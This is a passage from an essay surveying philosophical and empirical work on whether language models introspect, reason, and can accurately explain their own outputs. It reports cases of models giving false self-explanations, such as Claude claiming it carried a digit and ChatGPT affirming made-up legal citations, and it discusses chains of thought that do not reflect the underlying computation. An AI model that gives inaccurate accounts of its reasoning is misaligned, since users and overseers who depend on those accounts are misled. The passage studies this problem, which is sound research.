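Nisbett and Wilson, like many philosophers and psychologists, hold that people explain themselves in the same way as they explain others and sometimes get it wrong. Keeling objects that people seem to make a particular kind of mistake about themselves. They say they had a reason for their own attitude, but more readily attribute other people's attitudes to bias or character. She admits that nobody has tested this difference directly. The shoppers also had evidence against their explanations, since the stockings looked the same and they probably didn't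 remember weighing them up.

Keeling cites evidence against another account, on which people confabulate because they are embarrassed to say "I don't know". In some experiments, people confabulated even after researchers had told them that nobody would read what they wrote. She proposes instead that people feel a rational obligation to know their reasons, and that wanting to have met it leads them to find a reason where there was none. She therefore takes confabulation as evidence that people have a distinctive way of knowing why they hold their attitudes. But she acknowledges that her proposal is also compatible with the view that they find out by inference, because the desire could distort the inference.

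Another reply is that the experiment never tested introspection. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 paper on the stockings case, argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings and coming to prefer one pair, but unaware that its position caused the preference. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does little to defend models' self-explanations. An engineer who asks why a model chose option (B) wants to know whether the order of the options affected the choice, and the fact that people confabulate too does not make the model's answer more accurate.

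### Inference, introspection and making up one's mind

There are at least three ways in which someone might come to know her reasons, and each would require something different of a model.

A person could infer her own reasons from her behaviour, as she would infer someone else's. Similarly, a model used in a hospital could read a patient's notes and its own recommendation and conclude that the patient's age had probably decided the recommendation. With good enough evidence, this could be knowledge. For example, researchers could show the model how its recommendations change when they vary the patient's age, and the model could work out whether age affected them, but so could anyone else with the same results.

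Introspection is supposed to be more direct. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a family of views on which a mind represents its own states, either through a kind of inner sense or by forming thoughts about them. To introspect in this way, the model would have to internally represent the influence of age on the recommendation, and that representation would have to produce the explanation.

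People may also know their reasons by making up their minds. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Someone walking to a shop to buy milk does not need to watch where she goes to know why she is walking. Richard Moran developed a related idea about beliefs in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A woman asked why she thinks it will rain usually considers whether it will rain, not her own psychology. If she decides it will because rain is forecast, the forecast becomes her reason. Keeling's obligation comes from this tradition. Keeling thinks the woman ought to mention the forecast, and not just her tendency to trust authority figures, even if that tendency is also part of the explanation.

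This third way fits after-the-fact explanations poorly. When a doctor asks the model why it recommended admission, the model might consider the case again and settle on age. That could make age its reason for standing by the recommendation, but it can't change what produced the recommendation. The third way may fit a chain of thought better. If the model writes that age makes pneumonia more dangerous and its recommendation then depends on that sentence, it has done something like making up its mind. But on Moran's view, it would know its reason only if it could settle questions for itself, and a philosopher who accepts the taking condition would probably doubt that it can.

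### Two definitions of introspection for models

Most researchers studying whether models know about themselves have focused on introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition: a model's report about its own workings must be correct, and those workings must have helped cause the report. The process doesn't have to be direct, and the model doesn't need any access to itself that others lack. They note that some philosophers understand human introspection in much the same way, as people applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others.

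Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two examples. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, saying that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the description most likely imitated what human writers say, so it wasn't introspective.

The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the temperature is T, the probability of choosing that token is

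P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The lower a model's temperature, the more strongly sampling favours the tokens with the highest scores. Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature of Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, and asked it whether its temperature was high or low. The model noted that its recent answers had been consistent and not very creative, and estimated that the temperature was "relatively low". This counts as introspection on their definition because the temperature had affected the text, which led to the report. At a temperature of 1.5, the model did not answer the same question accurately.

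Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. An internal state caused his accurate report, but he learned about the fever in the same way anyone else in the room could have.

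What is missing is privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with the example of hunger: you can know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to go by your expression, your behaviour or what you tell them. Song and colleagues turn the idea into a test that compares methods. A model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a method m that is more reliable than every method m′ available to an outsider at the same computational cost or less:

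reliability(m) > reliability(m′) for every m′ with cost(m′) ≤ cost(m)

The outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation matters because researchers with enough computing power might be able to recover any internal state by analysing the model's activations. If the model could report the same state using little computation, its report would still save them that work. Song and colleagues argue that without such an advantage, a model's self-report is no more useful than an external evaluator's report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experimental evidence for privileged access as mixed.

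The statement about the patient's age meets neither definition. It is accurate, but the model's reliance on age did not cause it, and a doctor could have made the same guess with very little effort.

Neither definition defines knowledge. The lightweight one requires a report to be accurate and to have the right kind of cause, but a process that is accurate at one sampling temperature but not another may be too unreliable for knowledge. Privileged access isn't necessary for knowledge. The man with the thermometer knows he has a fever, and a model that studied good evidence about its own recommendations could know its reasons for them without introspecting.

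A model's knowledge of its own reasons also depends on what it has access to. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy, meaning how it tends to respond. A model could predict its responses well and still not know the reasons for them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reserving "introspection" for access to internal states and calling the broader ability "self-modelling".

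### Objections to the lightweight account

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that accounts like Comșa and Shanahan's leave out what makes introspection distinctive. She groups their definition with an earlier one by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who say that a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She makes three objections and thinks each is sufficient by itself.

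Zakharova argues that introspection takes time, so it requires a subject who lasts from beginning to end, and that language models have no such subject. Even Derek Parfit, who did not believe in a separate self, thought that a person's earlier and later states need the right causal connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Zakharova follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch in thinking that models lack these connections. Different data centres may process different steps of the same conversation, and only a written record, which the model rereads each time, links the steps. Playing a character who introspects is no more introspection than a fictional diary is.

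Defenders could reply that a subject might exist for just one pass through the model's layers. Zakharova accepts that some people will find this plausible, but it doesn't help much with reasons, because the model computes its answer and its explanation in different passes. A better reply is that the KV cache links those passes too, by carrying activations forward alongside the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model could sometimes report a concept whose only trace was in the cache. Zakharova could answer that a company can normally delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, and that stored activations are very different from a person's memories and beliefs. Still, a model may not need to be a lasting person to know why it gave its last answer, as long as the right information survives until it has finished explaining.

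**Errors about who is in the state.** I might be wrong about whether I am hungry. But the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that if I feel hungry, it makes no sense for me to wonder whether the hungry person is me. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. On one widely accepted view, it comes from the kind of information involved, which can only be about oneself. Gemini judged its temperature from text, and it could have judged another model's text in the same way. Zakharova compares this to someone who rereads a confused paragraph about elephants and concludes that the writer must have been anxious. The reader could reach that conclusion whether or not she wrote the paragraph herself.

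Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement is evidence about its inner states only if the statement is about that model and those states helped to cause it. When Šekrst asked a small chat model to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day. Similarly, a model's statement that "I relied on the patient's age" might only reflect what doctors usually say about cases like this one.

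This objection is convincing against the temperature example, but it doesn't apply to every possible self-report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four criteria proposed by Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers who traced Claude's addition:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.
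- The causal influence stays inside the model and does not pass through text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

Lindsey's third criterion would exclude the temperature example while allowing reports that draw on stored activations. A researcher could still mislead the model by copying in activations from another model, but people face a similar problem in principle. The philosopher Gareth Evans considered cases in which someone seems to remember an event from another person's life. He thought this wasn't real memory, so it didn't show that real memory can be wrong about whose past it concerns. Defenders could say the same about copied activations. They could also deny that introspection must be immune to this kind of error, a requirement Zakharova acknowledges is disputed. But if they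 adopt the third criterion, they give up part of what made the account lightweight.

Many systems monitor themselves without introspecting. The human body regulates its temperature by sweating, and a smart heating system measures the temperature in each room, adjusts the radiators and sends updates to its owner's phone. Zakharova argues that the lightweight account can't explain why these are not examples of introspection.

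Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system's states are not mental, but they don't require a system to represent its mental states as mental, so the monitoring process could be the same in both cases. Zakharova imagines a heating system whose readings closely match a person's mental states. On this account, the person could "introspect" by checking the display. Comșa and Shanahan would find this reply even harder to make, because they deliberately say "internal states" to avoid suggesting that models are conscious. They could accept that their concept is broad, since they call the temperature example "minimal", but then showing that a model introspects would be a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

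Lindsey's fourth criterion offers a way to distinguish introspection from other uses of internal states, and Singh and colleagues make a similar demand. They point out that a model uses its activations for everything it does, including judging whether a review is positive, which nobody would call introspection. A program could also print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports might be very accurate, and outsiders might have no equally easy way to match them, yet the program would not represent its activations as having been altered. Singh and colleagues conclude that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Researchers need experiments in which a model that represents its own states would give different reports from one that merely reacts to them and, ultimately, evidence about how the model is organised inside.

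## The case that models only imitate explanations

Sceptics argue that models explain themselves fluently because they write what a person would say, which may have nothing to do with how they reached their answers. They base this argument on how developers train models, how models generate text, and what the word "reasoning" means.

### The argument from training

Jack Lindsey and colleagues thought Claude had learned to explain addition from people, and that this was why it said it had carried the 1. Sceptics extend this account to self-explanations in general. Lindsey writes on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give models a "playbook" for acting as if they could introspect.

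Shiller, in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, asks what a model would gain from examining its own states at each stage of training. Developers first train it to predict text written by people, or sometimes by other models. A person might predict another person by looking inward, because their minds are alike, but a model's activations are probably a poor guide to a human author. Developers then reward the model for answers that users like, and producing those answers requires knowing about users. Finally, they train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and code. Introspection might help the model notice that it was on the wrong track, but it could also notice this by rereading its own text, just as it can criticise a paragraph by someone else.

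Even a model that could introspect might not do so when it writes "I". If you had to predict what a stranger in an online discussion would write about her mental images, your own would hardly matter. Nearly every "I" in a model's training text refers to somebody else, and Shiller sees no reason for the model to treat the "I" of a chat assistant differently.

A model's description of itself could also be true without introspection. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man will have him praise justice in an interview and turn down a villain's offer in another scene. It can write both from what it knows about Spider-Man, without examining anyone's mind. Shiller suggests that when a model takes risks and calls itself a risk-taker, both the behavior and the description may similarly come from its picture of the assistant.

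Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, extend the argument to chains of thought. They argue that "think step by step" prompts a model to reproduce the form of worked solutions from its training data, with each step narrowing what can plausibly come next. They predict that a model that adds by carrying would fail in a number system it had never seen, because it can't derive the rules. They report no experiments, and their prediction that models will do badly on structurally new problems has not held up well. Millière and Buckner note that models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

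Millière and Buckner's main reply is that sceptics often commit the "redescription fallacy": they infer that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and so can't reason. Sceptics who argue this way overlook the later stages of training, which have other aims. They also mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, but it has produced animals that can see and plan.

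*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) first named the fallacy and applied it equally to dismissals of models as "just" statistics or linear algebra. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) adds that such descriptions explain very little. A model predicts tokens whether it is answering a question about baseball or one about baking, so prediction alone can't explain why the answers differ.

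This is a good reply to anyone who says that models *cannot* report their reasons, but Shiller thinks developers could probably train a model to introspect. He claims that ordinary training gives us little reason to expect introspection, so we should look for other explanations first.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, offer a reply that also applies to this weaker claim. An explanation debunks a claim about a model's mind only if accepting the explanation means rejecting the claim, and the explanation is the better of the two. Often both can be true. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logic problem, so learning to predict text may involve learning to reason. But they concede that training is a rival explanation for why models report conscious experiences, because the training text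 is full of such reports.

Self-explanations look more like reports of experience than like reasoning. A model practices logic when it predicts the word "mortal" at the end of the syllogism about Socrates. When it predicts a stranger's "I carried the 1," however, it gets no practice in describing how it does addition itself. The argument that training only teaches models to imitate is therefore stronger against self-explanation than against reasoning.

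Sceptics must still show that imitation is the better explanation. In the addition case it is, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found no carrying. But a model can learn an explanation from human text whether or not that explanation is true of the model itself. A more informative version of the sceptics' claim would predict that a model's explanation stays the same when the process behind its answer changes.

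The evidence is easy to misread without a test of that kind. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which answer a teenager had written, then revealed the truth and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate and most confident when it judged the answers blind. The paper concludes that such explanations are a genre of plausible text and not a readout of the process. But if DeepSeek V4 did rely on stereotypes more than the other models, its explanations were correct. The result shows that naming a bias didn't go with better judgement, which doesn't mean the explanations were false.

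### The argument from process

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation by running again. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain. The same is true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. He contrasts exoplanations with explanations that researchers derive from the model's training data, weights or activations.

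His example of the danger is a group of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that the cases were in legal databases. That reply was no more reliable than the citations, since the same kind of process had produced both.

Sarkar calls it "theoretically impossible" for a model's explanation to reflect how it produced its output, but only if the model has no access to information about that process when it writes the explanation. His conclusion depends on this condition, which he doesn't establish.

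Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about chains of thought in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote "aha" while solving problems, and its developers presented this as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a person says "aha" when something has changed in her mind, but a model has no such internal state, and its next step differs from the last only because the text is one token longer.

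The best reply is that models do have an internal state, stored as activations in the KV cache. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* proves that the cache is an exact internal state in the engineering sense, so later computation needs nothing else from the past. Anyone could rebuild the cache from the text, just as they could rebuild a calculator's intermediate sums from the numbers typed in, but those sums are still part of how the calculator gets its answer. The important question is whether the model's stored intermediate results affect its explanation.

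Some of the intermediate conclusions a model stores affect what it does later. In an example from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a model read that something's status was "shipped", worked out that the right action was "deny", and stored this conclusion at later punctuation marks and line breaks. Interfering with those positions changed the model's decision.

Shiller describes an experiment by Lindsey that comes closer to asking for reasons. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation, and Claude usually disowned it. When he also added the activation pattern for bread to the model's earlier processing, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. The visible text was the same, so the stored activations must have changed Claude's answer.

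Shiller doubts that this is introspection. People online sometimes apologise for a stray word by saying that the cat walked across the keyboard, so a model that predicts their text has to track whether each word fits what came before. The added pattern may just have made "bread" seem to fit. That objection is reasonable, but the result still counts against Sarkar's condition, because on either interpretation what Claude said about its earlier output depended on its earlier computation.

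It is less clear that this route can carry reasons. Attention averages information from earlier positions, which blurs the details. Shiller thinks this may be why models are bad at counting the tokens in a phrase. In a 2024 test with phrases of 3 to 20 tokens, the best model was right only 12 percent of the time. A stored conclusion such as "deny" also doesn't include the steps that led to it, so even a model that could read the conclusion perfectly might have to guess why it reached it.

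### The argument from the concept of reasoning

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that models don't reason in the first place. The definitions he surveys describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking, but a language model only turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel, because the next step depends only on the current context.

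Højer then asks what logical behaviour would require of this function. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should barely affect the probabilities. If t(x) is the reworded text and V measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, then

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

for some small ε. And if y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model should be nearly certain to continue with y:

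κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly logical system would have ε = 0 and δ = 0. Training rewards a model for matching its training data and enforces neither condition, so the model is only as consistent as the patterns it has learned. Højer prefers to call what models do "inference" in the statistician's sense of moving from data to a prediction, which is a much weaker sense of the word than Boghossian's.

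This argument would also apply to programs that do follow logical rules. A program that checks proofs on a computer with limited memory is a Markov kernel too, because it gives one output a probability of 1. So being a kernel doesn't show that a language model doesn't follow logical rules, and we have to look at how it computes the probabilities. Højer acknowledges that a model's layers hide the structure of its kernel, and he leaves open whether they should change our description of it. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly note that explaining people in terms of neurons doesn't usually rule out explaining them in terms of beliefs.

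Requiring ε and δ to be zero would also disqualify people. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and that models make the same kind of mistake.

Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm called A* took, and the path it found. The models learned to write a similar record before giving a path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step. Whether a model's record was valid was only loosely related to whether its path was correct, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

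The researchers then trained models on records that belonged to different mazes. These models did as well as the earlier ones, or better. Accuracy fell only when the training examples mixed correct and swapped records. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths, but models that had learned from swapped records still produced almost entirely invalid records. Similarly, the group found that Llama and Qwen models answered ordinary questions better after training on wrong steps with right answers than after training on right steps.

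They suggest that a chain of thought may work as a helpful addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA such that

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

Nothing in this formula requires the extra text to make sense to a reader.

The maze results refute the assumption that a chain of thought must be meaningful if it improves the answers. They don't show that the steps never matter, because a model trained on scrambled records had no chance to learn to use them as steps. Claude, by contrast, did use the square root of 64 as a step when it wrote that it had. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning, but say this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it. The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares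 chains of thought to people thinking out loud, where what they say feeds back into their reasoning, though he thinks making such chains faithful and complete would be hard.

Part of this dispute is about words. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its everyday meaning. The researchers who popularised chains of thought in 2022 left open whether a model was actually "reasoning", but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in their paper's title. The complaint is fair, but sceptics can exploit definitions too. Shao and Cheng's "true reasoning" requires causal understanding, logical soundness and robust generalisation, among other things, a standard that plenty of human reasoning would not meet.

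### People confabulate too

Defenders of models often reply that people have the same failings. Besides Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) mentions patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. The hemisphere that controls speech will explain an action that the other one started, without access to the real cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then secretly switched their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Their wording differed little from that of people explaining real choices.

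Models sometimes get their reasons wrong, but that doesn't show that they never report them. If it did, people would never report their reasons either, since they also sometimes get them wrong. Lindsey likewise says that models' confabulations don't rule out genuine introspection on other occasions.

But if people explain themselves less reliably than we thought, that is a reason to trust people less, not to trust models more. The split-brain cases even support the sceptical view. These patients confabulate because the part of the brain that speaks is cut off from the cause of their behaviour, and Sarkar thinks models are always in that position. The comparison would favour models only if they resembled people whose explanations do sometimes draw on the decision itself.

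There is some reason to think people's explanations reflect genuine reasoning or knowledge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the switched-face experiments don't show that people make up every explanation afterwards. People may combine some internal evidence with guesswork. They can also reflect on their thoughts and catch their own mistakes, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* treats this ability as one that future models might acquire. Defenders of models' explanations need similar evidence about models, which human mistakes can't provide.

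Like people, models give false explanations that sound as good as their true ones. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested models on two technical tasks. When models chose settings for a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, their choices often worked but their explanations of why were wrong. When they tuned the training of another model, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The gap between success and correct explanation differed by 61 percentage points between the tasks, with a wide margin of error (33 to 91). The explanations were coherent in both tasks. They were about compilers and training, not the models' own reasons, but they show how little a reader can learn from fluency. Chacón Sartori would also require a "basing relation" between a model's explanation and its action, meaning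 that the reason the model gives is the one it acted on.

### Which arguments evidence could overturn

Sarkar's premise that a model generates its explanation in a new run holds for every ordinary language model. But models may differ in whether that run draws on the earlier computation. Researchers could test this by altering a model's stored results of the earlier computation while leaving the text unchanged. If the explanation changed to match, Sarkar's conclusion would be false of that model, at least on that kind of task.

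The same result would count against the argument from training, which only gives us a low initial expectation. A commenter on Shiller's essay reported a similar test, in which he added a concept's activation pattern to one of five sentences and asked the model which one. Larger models were more accurate. Shiller called the design an improvement, but found the results "suspiciously good" for such small models and wasn't ready to call them introspection. His argument would also be much weaker for a model that developers had trained to report its own states.

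If being a Markov kernel is enough to rule out reasoning, Højer's argument applies to all language models, and no experiment could count against it. Millière and Buckner object to sweeping claims of this kind for that reason. But researchers can measure ε and δ, and a model with very low values across many subjects would show little of the inconsistency Højer describes. Researchers can also test Kambhampati and colleagues' findings directly by changing a step in a particular model's chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

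## The case that models can reason and report their reasons

The main case that models can reason and report their reasons rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. The belief that it is raining, for example, comes from seeing or hearing rain and makes a person who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Any state with the same causes and effects is that belief, whether it consists of neurons firing or activations in a model. On this view, a system reasons if its internal states lead to one another as premises lead to a conclusion. It knows its reasons if it also has a state that tracks how it reached its answer and guides what it says when asked.

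Researchers can look for such roles. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on short programs in which variables refer to one another. If a = 5, b = a and c = b, for example, the network has to work out that c is 5. It first used shortcuts that depended on the particular variables and values, but later developed a general procedure for following the chain. Models trained on ordinary text can also develop a general circuit for solving syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe.

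### Two tests for belief

People usually reason from beliefs to further beliefs, so it matters whether models have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test for this by asking whether a model's internal states represent the world and whether the model has stable dispositions to act.

For the first test, they collect five conditions from different theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board.

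- The states must carry information about the world. From Othello-GPT's activations, a separate program could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.
- They must affect what the system does. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.
- They must lead to one another in ways that make sense as reasoning. Othello-GPT could predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game can reach.
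- Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent. After seeing which numerical codes match shades of red, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blues.
- A selection process must have given them their function. Training does this by keeping the settings that reduce a model's errors.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five. The third is the most doubtful, because later work suggests that Othello-GPT chooses moves with thousands of one-off rules rather than a few general principles. Belief also requires more than representation, since a model can represent a claim without accepting it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested programs meant to detect which statements a model takes to be true. The programs did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on.

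The second test concerns action. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein think a system that only writes text could meet this definition, because people also do a great deal by writing. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they divide a goal into steps, edit files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that they have beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification, although the user chose the goal.

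Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply would preserve the claim that the model has beliefs but undermine its self-explanations, since a model that says whatever pleases people would presumably do the same when they ask for its reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models pass the second test.

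### Beliefs that make sense of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour, without requiring any particular kind of internal state. Millière and Buckner describe a strong version by Cappelen and Dever, who start from the everyday observation that models answer questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so evidence that models answer questions is also evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. A sceptic can reply that even a railway timetable answers questions in a loose sense, and that the dispute is about whether models answer them in a stricter sense.

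In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer a way to measure how well this approach works. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts about the same unknown fact. In some they asked for a probability, and in others they asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet.

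If a model has a belief about the fact, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log[P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log[z / (1 − z)]

Here αⱼ is the model's general leaning towards "yes" on that prompt, and βⱼ, which must be positive, is how strongly its belief affects the answer. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

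The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed more confidence to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency. The instability objection is therefore weaker than it used to be, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no fact.

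Capable models could also report these beliefs. For the best of them, one stated probability was over 90 percent as useful for predicting the other answers as the z that Smolin and Wilder estimated from all the available answers. But stating a belief is different from giving the reasons for it. One model might put the chance of kidney disease at 70 percent because of the patient's age, and another because of her blood pressure. Both would have the same z, so this test can't show whether either could name its reason.

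Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several different chains of thought about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half the variation in the answers depended on which chain the model had written. This supports the idea that a model's beliefs are partly specific to a particular conversation. If someone opens a new conversation to ask a model about an earlier answer, the model may therefore have different beliefs than it had when it gave that answer.

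### Reasoning by imitation

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that models reason, but they don't claim that models have beliefs or understand what they write. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A model that writes out its steps can do this by breaking a problem into parts, trying an approach, noticing mistakes and using what it has written to decide what to do next. It learned the procedure by imitating people, but the procedure still works, just as a simulated calculation still gives a real answer.

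Kempt and Lavie point out that children also learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults often use shortcuts without understanding the principles behind them. If these count as reasoning, then reasoning doesn't require understanding, though understanding helps. They accept that models' reasoning is brittle without it. Models make mistakes that common sense would prevent, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows.

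Critics could object that a model has no "intellectual capacity" of its own, which the definition requires. A more practical concern is that the model may not use the written steps to solve the problem. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite research by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the written reasoning without changing the result. The maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest this. In such cases the model may still have solved the problem by reasoning, but its text doesn't show how. When the model does use a written step, as with Claude's square root of 0.64, the chain of thought is both part of the reasoning and an accurate record of it.

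### Explanations at the level of content

A woman who takes an umbrella because of the forecast can explain why without knowing anything about her neurons. Her explanation is about the content of her thoughts. Defenders can similarly argue that if a model recommends admitting a patient because of her age, "I relied on her age" is a good explanation even though it doesn't mention the model's activations.

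Kempt and Lavie discuss a related but stronger idea, that a model's written steps put into words the reasoning in its underlying computation. They add that people too may "merely verbalize" what happens in their brains. But they doubt that current models do this, because a model would have to match logical and semantic notions precisely to its own computations.

The weaker claim about content doesn't require such a precise match. Changing the patient's age can show that the model relied on age, whichever circuits it used. So the defenders are right that leaving out the mechanism doesn't make an explanation false.

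Claude's explanation of its sum is still wrong, though, because "I carried the 1" is a false claim about content, the level at which Claude was explaining. Some causes, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, also don't belong in this kind of explanation, although an engineer looking for a fault needs to know about them.

### What mathematical proofs show

Sceptics used to point to simple puzzles that models got wrong. Millière and Buckner mention models that could solve advanced mathematics problems but failed variations of the puzzle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Many sceptics concluded that models only recombine memorised examples.

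Recent mathematical results refute that argument. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 major results on a single day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The next month, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of that hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody had proved these results before, so the models could not have memorised the proofs. If models still fail some easy puzzles, that only shows that their reasoning is uneven.

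These achievements are strong evidence of reasoning by any standard based on what a system can do. Someone who accepts the taking condition could still ask whether the models took their premises to support their conclusions. The achievements also don't show that models can accurately describe how they found the proofs. A proof gives reasons to believe a theorem, but it usually leaves out the failed attempts and guesses that led to it, even when a human writes it. Lean can check that a step follows from earlier ones, but it can't determine why the model tried that step.

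A model can also be much better at proving something than at explaining the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from throughout the paper.

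Astra's answer shows that a model can explain an argument, but someone who had no part in finding a proof can do that too. Within a month, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture on the new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). She could explain the proof because she had studied it. A model could explain its own proof in the same way, without having access to the process that produced it.

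### Whether attribution becomes too cheap

If behaviour is all that matters, some very simple systems might count as having minds. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of every possible exchange. It would behave exactly like an intelligent speaker, so interpretationists seem committed to saying that it has beliefs. It could also pass Smolin and Wilder's test, because they look only at answers. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

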